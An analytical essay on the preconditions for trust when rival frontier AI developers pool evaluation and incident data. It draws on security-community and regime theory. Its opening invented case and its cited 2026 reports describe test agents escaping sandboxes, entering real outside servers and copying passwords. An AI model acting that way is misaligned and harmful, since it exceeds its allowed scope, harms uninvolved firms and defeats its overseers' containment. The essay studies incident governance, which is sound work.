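# Preconditions for Trust When Competing AI Developers Share Evaluation and Incident Data

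## What developers would pool, and what trust means here

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and they keep records of what goes wrong. Most of this knowledge stays inside the company that produced it. Researchers, officials and some of the developers themselves have proposed pooling it, often through a consortium, a standing body in which several competitors exchange information under agreed rules. But these companies compete for customers, staff and technical lead, so each would be giving its rivals useful information. People who study the problem disagree about whether developers can pool such data before they adopt common internal standards, or whether shared standards, an institution or an outside enforcer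 must come first. Part of that debate draws on older theories of how states come to trust one another.

In an invented case, a developer is testing an agent, an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The agent's task is to break into a mock company network. Someone has left a network setting wrong, so the supposedly sealed test environment has a route to the internet. The agent finds the route, treats a small hosting firm's server as part of the exercise and copies a file of passwords. An engineer notices eleven hours later and stops the run. Nobody has lost money or customer data. When staff search the older logs, they find two earlier runs in which agents probed the same gap and gave up. Five rival developers run similar tests and could check their own settings that afternoon if they knew. The developer's lawyers believe that it must tell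 the hosting firm and that no law obliges it to tell anyone else, so it has to decide whether to tell its five rivals.

Events in 2026 came close to this. Agents broke out of test environments and entered other companies' systems, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's legal threshold for reporting. The public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, the developers, the breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in existing reporting laws.

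### What the company could share

There is demand for this kind of exchange. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. But some information is much more sensitive than other information, and the company in the invented case holds at least six kinds.

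| Kind of data | In the invented case | Who gains | What the sharer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | How well the agent did at breaking in | Rivals with models of similar ability; governments | The strength of its models, and so its place in the race |
| Test methods | The design of the mock network and the scoring | Every developer, most of all those with small safety teams | Know-how that was costly to build |
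| Attacks on safeguards | The way out of the sealed environment | Developers whose safeguards have the same flaw, and their users | A working attack on its own systems until it has a fix |
| Incident reports | The account of the break-in at the hosting firm | Developers that run similar tests; possible victims | Its reputation, and evidence for a lawsuit |
| Near misses | The two earlier runs that came to nothing | Developers that have not yet had the incident | Signs that it had warning, which hurt it in court and in the press |
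| Root-cause findings | Why the setting was wrong, and why the agent took a real server for a mock one | Everyone who trains or tests in a similar way | Trade secrets about training, and an admission of fault |

Developers can share an evaluation method without sharing its results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing avoids the blind spots of any single company, and that exchanging methods reduces duplicated work and raises the minimum standard across the industry. A developer that shares the design of its mock network reveals some of its engineering. If it also reports that its next model finished the task in forty minutes, rivals learn how far ahead it is and may speed up their own work. Terms under negotiation in September 2026 would limit this kind of disclosure. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate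 landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, which relays a report by The Information, each company would test only the other's commercial models and neither would keep the other's data. The terms would therefore exclude unreleased models, from which a rival would learn most.

When a developer shares an attack on its safeguards, its exposure depends largely on timing. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, can work on several companies' models, so a warning may help the recipients within hours. But until the developer that shared the jailbreak fixes the vulnerability, every recipient has a working attack on that developer's product. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that developers accepted the principle of sharing early, in their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which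 included working toward the sharing of "attempts to circumvent safeguards".

A company that reports an incident bears the burden of disclosure, while many others benefit. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason developers tend to publicise their successes and keep quiet about failures. They proposed a neutral third party that would collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes that insurers lead the collection, calls anonymity an "eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be true for an insurer with thousands of policyholders, but it is doubtful among six frontier developers, because specialists could often guess the company from the type of model, the kind of test and the date. Removing those details would protect the company but also take out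 much of the information its rivals need.

A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. It seems easier to disclose because it has no victim, but the two earlier runs may be the most awkward records in the company's files. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses qualify as incidents and whether an event must have caused actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the boundary between incidents and near misses as an unsolved question. Until it is settled, a developer that counts near misses broadly will look worse than one that counts hardly any.

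Root-cause findings are probably the most useful data for a rival that wants to avoid the same failure, but outsiders are badly placed to supply them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four public collections of AI incidents, all built on news or other public reports, and none requires an entry to state the mechanism behind an agent's failure. Each developer has detailed logs of its own failures but can see little of anyone else's. In the invented case, an honest explanation of why the agent mistook a real server for a mock one might have to describe how the company trained the agent, which the company would be very reluctant to share with a competitor.

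### Sharing, reporting and response

Telling rivals is only one of the tasks that follow the break-in. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, separates the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry non-profit that runs a voluntary exchange among its members, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

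Incident response means containing an event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The company closes the route to the internet, gets the hosting firm to change its passwords and works out what else the agent touched. Its own technical, legal and security staff lead the response, usually in a hurry and with incomplete information.

Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Information goes one way, from company to authority, within a deadline and usually because a law requires it. Whether an event is reported depends heavily on the criteria. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, although the same breach fell short of California's threshold.

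Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge in several directions, usually voluntary and focused on future risks. No single event has to trigger it. The warning to the five rivals would count, and so would a routine monthly exchange of test methods when nothing has gone wrong.

Trust matters mainly for voluntary sharing, because a company with a legal duty to report must do so whether or not it trusts the recipient. The Forum expects companies that share by choice to stop once they fear that disclosure will bring a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a loss to competitors. The brief therefore assigns near misses and minor events to voluntary channels, and warns that companies will hold back if joining an exchange can itself trigger a duty to report. This account of incentives is persuasive, but it also suits the Forum's members, since they are among the companies bound by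 reporting laws and a narrow duty leaves more to their discretion. The Forum keeps its own exchange separate from these laws, stating in its slides for a workshop of NIST (2026), the US standards agency, that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

### Trust, and reliance without trust

If the company does tell the five, it then depends on what they do with the knowledge. Scholars have described this kind of dependence in several ways. The sociologist Diego Gambetta wrote in 1988 that trusting someone means thinking he is likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with him. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, cite Gambetta and add that the trusting party must have something to lose. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the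 other party will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that other party.

Political scientists have applied the idea to states. Aaron Hoffman says that A trusts B when A's interests depend on B's behaviour and A predicts that B will at least do no harm. Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation. Wheeler (2008) quotes both and finds accounts like Kydd's insufficient. He follows the philosopher Martin Hollis, for whom trust in the full sense means expecting others to do what is right even when they could gain by doing otherwise. On this view, a party that keeps its promises only while it benefits from them has given nobody a reason to trust it.

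Trust between rival developers can mean a willingness to be exposed to another party's choices because one expects it not to exploit that exposure. This definition is close to Mayer and colleagues' and leaves open whether the expectation rests on the rival's interests or on its sense of obligation. Hollis would object to leaving this open, but a definition that settled it would prejudge part of the dispute over what must come first.

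Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive, and integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The model was built for one person trusting another within an organisation, so it fits companies only roughly, but it separates two worries that the developer in the invented case ought to have. One rival may have bad motives, and brief a journalist, show the report to the developer's customers or search the root-cause finding for training ideas. Another may mean well but be careless, and keep the report where a hacker or a departing employee can take it. These worries need different safeguards, because a pledge of good faith doesn't prevent carelessness and a security audit doesn't prevent malice. Competitors presumably feel little benevolence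 towards each other, so trust between them has to rest mostly on integrity and ability.

A developer can also share without trusting anyone. Mayer and colleagues describe cooperation without trust when outside controls will punish deceit, when nothing important is at stake, or when the other side's own motives already lead it to behave as one would wish. Diplomacy between adversaries often works like this. CSIS's *America Needs the Trust of Its Friends, Not Its Adversaries* argues that a deal with an adversary needs a way to check whether the other side is keeping its word, and real gains and losses that depend on whether it does. If the five rivals had signed a contract with heavy damages for misuse, and an auditor could detect a breach, the developer would be relying on enforcement, but from outside it would appear to trust the others. A working exchange is therefore weak evidence that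 its members trust one another.

### Internal norms and the word "precondition"

Integrity, in the sense above, depends on principles, and a company's principles show in its daily work. Its internal norms are the standards it actually applies in deciding what to test, what to record, when to stop, and who may overrule whom. Under its norms, one developer might class the escape as an incident, halt every test of that type, and let the head of security keep them halted over the product team's objections. A rival might log the same event as a successful break-in, correct the setting, and resume the next morning. The rival's incident count would be lower, and a consortium that added the two companies' counts together would be combining figures that measure different things.

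Published policy is an uncertain guide to these norms. Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they intend to handle severe risks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds the wording on sharing in one of them fairly vague, with verbs such as "may" and "aim to". A competitor reading this wording cannot tell whether the company would disclose the break-in, or who inside it would decide. Mayer and colleagues require only that the trusting party find the other's principles *acceptable*, so two developers with different norms could in theory trust each other if each knew the other's norms and could accept them.

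The claim that common norms are a precondition for pooling can mean that they are necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. If they are necessary, no lasting exchange occurs without them, and one well-documented lasting exchange among companies with different norms would refute the claim. If they are sufficient, companies that have them will exchange data, and companies that have them but keep their data to themselves would refute the claim. If they are helpful, exchange starts sooner, goes deeper or lasts longer where they exist, which only a comparison of many cases can establish. The answer may also vary with the data, because sharing a jailbreak warning requires far less trust in the recipients than sharing a root-cause finding that reveals a training method.

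Four views compete over what has to come first:

- Trust grows out of repeated dealings and values that the parties come to share, so deep pooling has to wait until developers have built up both.
- Institutions can work before trust exists, and trust may follow from them, as Hoffman, in *Building Trust*, argues of agreements that shield governments from the worst outcomes and guarantee them a voice.
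- Outside authority and verification must come first, because rivals will share honestly only when someone can check what they disclose and penalise those who cheat.
- Rivals should share little, because exchange among competitors can leak secrets, weaken competition and bring the companies into conflict with competition law.

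## The view that trust grows from repeated dealings and shared values

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and neither now plans for another. Political scientists call such a group of states a security community, one whose members dependably expect to settle their disputes without war. Scholars who study how these communities form have explained in detail how trust might develop between parties that began as rivals. Those who think AI developers must build trust before pooling sensitive data can draw most of their argument from this work.

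### Compatible values

Richard Van Wagenen proposed the term "security community" in the early 1950s, according to Adler and Barnett's *Security Communities* (1998). Karl Deutsch, Van Wagenen and six colleagues gave the idea its first full treatment in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), which drew on historical cases to ask how people might abolish war. They described an amalgamated kind, in which formerly independent units merge under a common government, as the American states did, and a pluralistic kind, in which governments stay legally independent but are confident that they will not fight each other. Deutsch's team came to think the pluralistic kind was the more promising way to end war over large areas. For AI companies, amalgamation would mean a merger, while a consortium whose members keep competing is closer to the pluralistic kind.

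An essay on E-International Relations lists the conditions Deutsch found for pluralistic communities. Members' major values must be compatible, at least those that bear on political decisions. Governments must be able to respond to each other's needs and messages quickly, adequately and without violence. They must also be able to predict each other's behavior.

These conditions apply fairly easily to the developer in the invented case, whose test agent escaped and copied passwords from a hosting firm. Its values are compatible with a rival's if both companies think an escape is serious enough to stop work, even if they disagree about whether to publish their models. The rival is responsive if the engineer who gets the warning checks the network settings that afternoon and calls back. It is predictable if the developer can be fairly sure that the rival won't use its account of the break-in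 in a sales pitch. Responsiveness and predictability depend on conduct, so a company could start to demonstrate them within a few months of working with a rival, without adopting anyone else's standards.

Deutsch asked only for compatible values, a weaker requirement than common ones. Möller's *Capitalizing on Difference* (2003) argues that later scholars substantially altered this idea by replacing "compatible" with "common". He writes that in northern Europe in the 1990s, this shift accompanied calls for the formerly socialist countries to adapt to norms that the West prescribed, and he warns that people may only weakly absorb such norms. Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) describes identity in Deutsch's middle ground between anarchy and statehood as "communal but not common". According to Koschut's *Eine Gemeinschaft der Gemeinschaften*, even the transatlantic community, the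 model for much of this literature, has less uniform norms than people usually assume. Möller's warning applies to any consortium whose largest member writes the safety standard for the rest, because the smaller companies might adopt the standard without changing what they do.

Deutsch thought that communication held communities together, and that trade, migration, tourism and educational exchange would gradually give people a sense of "we". He measured progress by whether these flows grew faster between societies than within them. Adler and Barnett admire the idea but think this measure missed too much. It recorded the volume of contact but overlooked the relationships that formed as a result, and Deutsch paid little attention to international organisations or to the officials and business leaders in charge.

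### From first contacts to trust

Adler and Barnett rebuilt the theory as a sequence. First, something gives states a reason to coordinate, such as a new technology, an economic change, a common enemy or a new way of understanding their situation. The states don't need to trust each other at this point, because they cooperate for the gains they expect.

Whether anything more develops depends on power and knowledge, which Adler and Barnett treat as the structure within which states act. Strong states can pressure others to comply, but they can also attract them, as western Europe attracted the former Eastern bloc countries, which asked to join before anyone invited them. Knowledge here means shared understandings of legitimate conduct. Liberal democracy is the usual candidate for such an understanding, though Adler and Barnett allow that a shared commitment to economic development might also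 work.

Within that structure, states deal with each other more often and on more subjects. Organisations set rules for these dealings and check that members keep them. They also bring officials together regularly, and some change their minds about what their country wants. Adler and Barnett call this social learning, and they distinguish it from finding a better way to pursue an existing goal. A government that learns in this way comes to see its neighbour, and perhaps itself, differently.

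All this produces mutual trust and a collective identity, which Adler and Barnett regard as the immediate conditions for a dependable peace. They define trust as believing despite uncertainty. Some trust has to exist before a collective identity can form, and that identity then deepens the trust.

They divide the process into nascent, ascendant and mature phases. Developers have nothing exactly equivalent, but a rough translation is possible.

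| Phase | Between states | A comparable stage between developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | States coordinate for mutual gain and set up third parties to check that everyone keeps the bargain | Companies exchange jailbreak warnings in a fixed format, and an outside body confirms that each has contributed |
| Ascendant | States share intelligence and buy weapons on the assumption that the others will do their part; checking matters less | Companies share near misses, and one drops a costly test because it relies on a rival's version |
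| Mature | War plans no longer treat fellow members as possible enemies, although rivalry over other matters goes on | Companies hand over root-cause findings without planning for misuse, while still competing for customers |

Adler and Barnett hold that organisations can come before common norms. In the nascent phase, states create organisations "to verify in the absence of trust", and those organisations help to produce the trust that later makes much of the checking unnecessary. Ole Wæver, who wrote the chapter on western Europe in their volume, regards NATO at its founding as little more than a strategic alliance. The governments that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Gulf Cooperation Council were worried largely about their own survival in office. Regime theorists, who study the rules on which states' expectations converge, would accept much of this,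 but Adler and Barnett also expect the members' interests to change, not only their calculations.

If the theory holds for AI developers, companies that distrust each other could form a consortium now, with auditors and narrow rules, but they would share more sensitive data only after years of dealings had changed how they saw one another. This progress would not be automatic. Adler and Barnett describe the process as path-dependent, meaning that early and sometimes accidental choices shape what is possible later, and they think the forces that build a community can also break it up.

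### Practice before belief

Some later writers doubt that trust comes mainly from changes of belief. In *The Logic of Practicality* (2008), Vincent Pouliot argued that much of what officials do comes from know-how they rarely put into words. On his account, peace holds between two countries when their security officials treat diplomacy as the obvious way to handle a dispute and don't seriously consider anything else. In *The Spread of Security Communities*, published the same year, Adler similarly argued that NATO drew central and eastern European countries into its security community in the 1990s partly through communities of practice, which are groups of practitioners who learn and apply a common way of working. Shared expectations of self-restraint grew out of their work together.

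The border between the United States and Canada offers some support for this view. In his chapter for Adler and Barnett's volume, Sean Shore finds that demilitarisation forced both countries to reconsider what they had believed about each other. Politicians and writers built the story of the undefended border into a North American identity only afterwards. If developers followed the same path, an engineer who found a flaw that also affected a rival would eventually call the rival routinely, instead of first asking the legal department for permission. The developers would not need to negotiate a statement of common values beforehand. However, it is difficult to tell whether such a habit is settled or has just never been tested by a strong incentive to break it.

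South-East Asia is a harder test, because its governments had neither liberal democracy nor much common culture to build on. Amitav Acharya argues that ASEAN's members developed shared habits and symbols, known as the ASEAN Way, which relied on consultation, consensus and non-interference. In his account, these habits gradually gave the members a regional identity that included handling disputes peacefully. If he is right, rivals with different internal systems can build a community around the way they deal with each other.

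His critics think he mistook courtesy for integration. David Martin Jones and Michael Smith argued in *Making Process, Not Progress* (2007) that ASEAN's norms could sustain only limited and bureaucratically rigid dealings between governments. Fighting between members also counts against the more hopeful reading, since Thailand and Cambodia clashed across their border in 2011 and again in 2025. Adler and Barnett observe that states in a developing community tend to avoid subjects that could cause trouble at home, and become willing to answer to each other even for domestic conduct only later, if at all. A consortium of AI developers could easily get stuck at the same point. Its members might meet every month, exchange test methods and get on well, but never ask why one of them has reported no incidents for a year.

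### Small first steps

In diplomacy, confidence-building measures are modest actions that rivals take to reduce suspicion before they are ready for anything binding. They date from the Cold War and include direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, invitations to observe military exercises, and exchanges of data on troop movements. They are often voluntary, and governments can change or drop them more easily than a treaty. In terms of the theory, they belong to the nascent phase.

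*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a workshop held that year by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Its authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, who wrote in a personal capacity. The paper deals mainly with accidents and misunderstandings between states, but it notes that developers as well as governments could carry out the measures, since private companies build most of the models. The proposed measures include crisis hotlines, incident sharing, labels that show whether AI produced a piece of content, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. The paper also proposes joint red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and table-top exercises, which rehearse a crisis on paper.

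Shoker and colleagues concluded that a hotline may work only where the parties already share some values about the risks, so a measure intended to build trust may itself need some trust to begin with. In February 2023, for example, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Researchers offered several explanations, including that Chinese officers saw such transparency as a disadvantage and that nobody wanted to be blamed for a mistake. Shoker and colleagues suggested that joint red teaming, exercises and incident sharing could provide evidence about the risks and reassure each side that taking part would not weaken it. AI developers might reasonably rehearse an invented break-in together before any of them has to report a real one.

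Participants in the workshop could not say which model behaviours should count as incidents, why anyone would take part in incident sharing, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They thought some sharing could begin with an informal meeting among people at different labs who already knew each other. A larger scheme might need a coordinating body like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. They also considered system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results. Outsiders often cannot check these, and adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do, so the authors wanted joint red teaming alongside the cards.

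The proposals rest partly on the idea that safety and performance are separate lines of research, so rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research private. This works for tools that detect AI-generated images, but less well for root-cause findings and test results, which can reveal what a company wants to keep from its rivals.

### What developers already have in common

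Leaving aside how far a company resembles a state, developers have several of the ties that the theory treats as helpful. People often move between them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024. Someone who has worked at both companies knows how each classifies an escape and whom to call about it, which makes each more predictable to the other. Deutsch would have counted such moves as integration. But Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's attention to safety as he left, and a departing researcher may also take ideas that the old employer wants to keep. Adler and Barnett's complaint about counting flows applies here, since the same transfer can leave two companies closer or more suspicious.

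Joint papers, such as the 2023 workshop report, also create ties. Its contributors had to agree on terms and a list of proposals, and they presumably came away knowing whom to trust at the other companies. However, executives and lawyers make most decisions about releasing incident reports. Adler and Barnett's account of how learning changes policy focuses mainly on people with access to power. Friendship between safety researchers may matter little if their superiors have never met or meet only in litigation.

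Developers also share a research culture. Their staff attended many of the same universities and conferences, read the same papers and use the same vocabulary. This gives them some of the shared knowledge the theory requires. But a common vocabulary can hide differences in what each company logs as an incident.

A common outside threat could give competing developers a more urgent reason to cooperate. All of them have to worry about model theft and about criminals who share jailbreaks. Adler and Barnett accept that such a threat is a common trigger for cooperation, but add that cooperation against an enemy looks, at the start, just like an ordinary alliance. An alliance of this kind would support the exchange of attack data but give a company little reason to admit its own near misses. The threat also determines who belongs. If American developers come together mainly out of fear of Chinese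 ones, they will probably not warn the Chinese companies about faults that all their systems share.

Trust also depends on stability within each member. *Domestic Instability and Security Communities* argues that a security community cannot exist where large-scale violence persists within a member state, because the disorder makes neighbours uncertain and inhibits trust. Companies have milder troubles, but these can also create uncertainty among their partners. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, and he returned within five days. A rival that had shared confidential reports with OpenAI that month could not have known who would be running the company days later, or whether earlier promises of confidentiality would hold.

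### Why exchange might stay shallow

Suppose that six developers agree to exchange incident reports and have nothing in common except the contract. None can easily tell whether the reports it receives are complete. A company records a near miss only if someone there thinks it is worth writing down, so what gets shared depends on internal norms that the contract barely affects. An auditor with access to the logs could catch some omissions, but probably not an event that no one recognised as a warning.

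Uneven luck adds to the difficulty, because some developers will have more incidents than others. A developer whose agents escape three times in a year would hand over three embarrassing reports and might get none back. Adler and Barnett distinguish associations, where members expect a prompt return for each thing they give, from communities, where members give without keeping close accounts because they expect to benefit over the long run. The developer would soon stop sharing in an association but might continue in a community.

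Rivals also have to interpret what they receive. Adler and Barnett point out that when France left NATO's integrated command and kept its own nuclear force, its allies did not treat French weapons as a military threat, yet the same countries were alarmed that Iraq or Iran might acquire nuclear weapons. They judged the weapons by what they already believed about the owner. Similarly, a frank account of the break-in might convince one rival that the company is conscientious and another that it is reckless, and a company that expects the harsher reading will write a less frank account. These reasons make it plausible that companies without compatible values would share jailbreak warnings and test methods but not near misses, though nobody has tested this on AI companies.

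The evidence from states points in the same direction but proves little, because the countries differed in many ways besides their values. The United States was far more powerful than both Canada and Mexico. In Adler and Barnett's volume, Shore finds that this imbalance did not prevent deep trust with Canada. Guadalupe González and Stephan Haggard find that it hindered cooperation with Mexico, and that American doubts about Mexico's stability and democracy hindered it even more. In the Gulf, cooperation in one field seldom spread to others.

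A sceptic can add that scholars fitted the theory to cases that had already succeeded. Scholars who start from a peaceful region and look back will usually find shared values, and they may mistake effects of the peace for its causes. The charge is less fair to Deutsch, whose cases included political unions that broke up, such as Norway and Sweden's. It has more force against the later framework, which Adler and Barnett built partly from earlier studies of peaceful change. They did include the Gulf, a poor candidate for a security community, and they admit that nearly all their contributors found cases that departed significantly from the model. Wæver notes a related difficulty with western Europe, where too many theories are compatible with the same peace for the case to show which is right.

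Charles Tilly, a sociologist who contributed a critical chapter to Adler and Barnett's volume, argued that showing that a community exists and how it formed does not explain how it keeps the peace. He also noted that most states in sub-Saharan Africa had avoided large wars with each other since 1945 without the formal organisations prominent in accounts of Europe. He doubted that trust generally comes from repeated dealings between two parties, and thought it came instead from dealings in which third parties also have a stake and can monitor the two, guarantee their promises or support them. If Tilly is right, a monthly call between two developers will build little trust unless someone else, perhaps a large customer or an insurer of both, can see how each handles what the other tells it.

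## The view that institutions can work before trust exists

An insurer that covers two rival developers and can inspect both companies' records is a small institution. Each developer can rely on what the other reports because the insurer would probably notice a lie, even if neither thinks any better of the other. Political scientists developed a general account of such arrangements, called regime theory, in the 1970s and 1980s. In its best-known version, parties that distrust each other can cooperate out of self-interest if they have rules that make agreements easy to reach and broken promises easy to notice. Unlike members of a security community, members of a regime may never stop regarding each other as dangerous. If the theory carries over to AI, the six developers in the invented case could start exchanging incident reports before they agree on how to run their own laboratories.

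### What a regime consists of

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) sets out the standard definition of a regime, which came out of a conference on the subject. A regime consists of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which the parties' expectations converge in one area of international affairs. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) illustrates these parts with the monetary arrangements governments made after the Second World War. The last column below applies them to an invented exchange among AI developers.

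| Part | Meaning | Post-war monetary regime | Incident exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs about facts, causes and what is right | Governments should free up trade and payments | A flaw in one company's test environment probably exists in others |
| Norms | Standards of behaviour, stated as rights and obligations | No government manipulates its exchange rate for national advantage | A member that finds such a flaw owes the others a warning |
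| Rules | Specific instructions and prohibitions | Pegged exchange rates, from 1958 to 1971 | The warning goes out within three days, in a set format |
| Procedures | The usual ways of making and carrying out joint decisions | Governments consult each other when a rate has to change | The members' heads of security vote on new rules |

Krasner treats principles and norms as the core of a regime. Extending the developers' deadline from three days to ten would change a rule within the same regime, but they would replace or lose the regime if they began treating each warning as a favour to trade for something else. He also separates regimes from agreements, which are often one-off deals. The arrangement OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026 to test each other's commercial models would be an agreement unless it grew into a standing practice with its own expectations.

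This definition makes it hard to show that institutions can come before common norms, because norms are one of its four parts. Krasner also holds that conduct within a regime must involve "some sense of general obligation", not only short-term calculation. His example is reciprocity, where a state gives something up now and expects others to do the same for it later, although nothing specifically obliges them to. He compares this to friendship, in which favors don't have to balance at every moment. This is fairly close to how Adler and Barnett describe members of a community.

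Keohane wrote that if norms were moral duties that bind people regardless of their interests, a regime based strictly on self-interest would be "a contradiction in terms". He therefore counts any standard of behaviour as a norm, whether the parties adopted it out of conviction or out of self-interest. Arthur Stein thinks a regime can do without principles altogether and gives the oil exporters' cartel OPEC as an example.

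For AI developers, the dispute is easier to settle than it looks, because a regime's norms are about what members owe each other and need not cover how a company runs its own tests. Two developers could both accept a duty to warn each other about shared flaws while disagreeing about whether a company should halt all testing when an agent escapes. On Keohane's reading, a consortium needs a few norms from the day it starts, but its founders can write them into a contract. That contract would still depend on each member's internal norms for recognising a flaw.

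### How rules can stand in for trust

Keohane's opponents, the realists, see world politics as a contest among states with no authority above them. They assume that governments are rational and care only about their own welfare. Keohane accepted these assumptions for the sake of argument and tried to show that cooperation could still follow.

He starts with the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. More trust wouldn't help, because a player who was certain the other would cooperate could still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

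The result can change when the same players expect to meet again. A player who defects today gains once and may then suffer retaliation for a long time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found in simulations that a simple strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move did well across many situations, so long as players valued the future enough. Keohane also imagines that the two prisoners belong to the Mafia. They will keep quiet, because anyone who confesses can expect other members to kill him. Belonging to a lasting organisation changes what each prisoner stands to gain, without making either more ethical.

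A regime can change the incentives less violently. Part of its value is that it reduces bargaining. Without a standing arrangement, if the developer in the invented case wanted to send its rivals a confidential warning, its lawyers would have to negotiate five separate contracts, probably while the rivals were still running the faulty tests. Six companies would need fifteen contracts to cover every pair, but only one common agreement, and adding each new kind of report to it would take little work.

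Keohane gives even more weight to information. He borrows from the economist George Akerlof, who described a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers offer less to cover the risk, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and both sides miss deals that would have benefited them. Incident reports have the same problem. When a rival reports almost nothing for a year, a developer can't tell whether the rival had few incidents or hid them. The developer will trust the rival's promises less, even if the rival is careful and honest. A regime helps by setting standards that members can use to judge each other, and often by employing a secretariat that gives them all the same information.

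Openness can therefore be an advantage. American officials often complain that their government leaks, but Keohane argues that foreign governments can more easily judge whether an open government means what it promises. A secretive government may be just as sincere and still fail to convince them. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets outsiders examine its testing could be a more attractive partner than one that has better tests but keeps them secret.

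Regimes also link separate issues. Keohane imagines a government that wants import quotas to protect its makers of nuts and bolts but holds back because breaking the trade rules could make it harder to sell its semiconductors abroad. Similarly, a developer tempted to hide an incident might report it for fear of losing its rivals' jailbreak warnings. But Keohane doubts that members can rely on retaliation, since the member that punishes a cheat bears the burden while everyone else benefits. By the time he wrote, governments had used the retaliation provisions of the main trade agreement, the GATT, only once, and to little effect.

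Keohane therefore puts more weight on reputation. A government that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements later, and no one else has to sacrifice anything to punish it. Citing the legal scholar Philip Heymann, he adds in a footnote in *After Hegemony* that reputation gives a party a reason to keep its word only if its actions are not secret. Tariffs are hard to keep secret because importers pay them, but an AI agent's escape from a test environment may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs.

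### Why regimes are hard to start

Keohane thinks regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Once one exists, its members have contacts, habits and information that they would lose by leaving. Before then, prospective members face the difficulties and suspicions that the regime is supposed to reduce. The United States used its dominance to set up the main economic regimes after 1945, and the oil crisis of the 1970s led oil-consuming countries to found the International Energy Agency. Keohane argues that a small group can manage without a dominant power, but he doesn't claim that it is easy.

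One argument for this view comes from research on companies. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied industries with only a few large firms, built a model in which communication and cooperation between firms settle at either a high or a low level. Conditions must improve a great deal before firms move from the low level to the high one, and worsen a great deal before they fall back. If AI developers behave the same way, they might be able to sustain deep exchange even though they do not have it now. They might simply need a shock or a powerful sponsor to start it.

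Another difficulty is getting the strongest members to join. Keohane observes that when states share research, the weak ones are keenest to join because they have much to gain and little to give, but the effort fails without the strong ones. He cites a study which found that commercial interests and national rivalries seemed to have blocked extensive cooperation in the International Energy Agency's joint energy research. If AI developers set up an exchange of evaluation methods, those with small safety teams would probably join first. Those with the best methods would have to be persuaded that they would get something in return.

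Critics doubted that regimes did much. Susan Strange, in *Cave! Hic Dragones*, attacked the idea as an imprecise academic fad and wanted scholars to study the underlying bargains instead. Krasner quotes her view that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interests shift. Her objection would apply to a consortium that worked well while its members were roughly equal and collapsed once one of them became stronger than the rest. Keohane agrees that powerful members largely shape regimes, but thinks regimes can outlive the balance of power in which they began. He also warns that a regime can serve its members at everyone else's expense. One of his examples is the pre-war oil industry, where a few companies agreed not to compete.

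### Problems that need monitoring and problems that do not

An exchange may need much less enforcement for some kinds of data than for others. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) distinguishes two situations in which self-interested states would rather decide jointly than separately.

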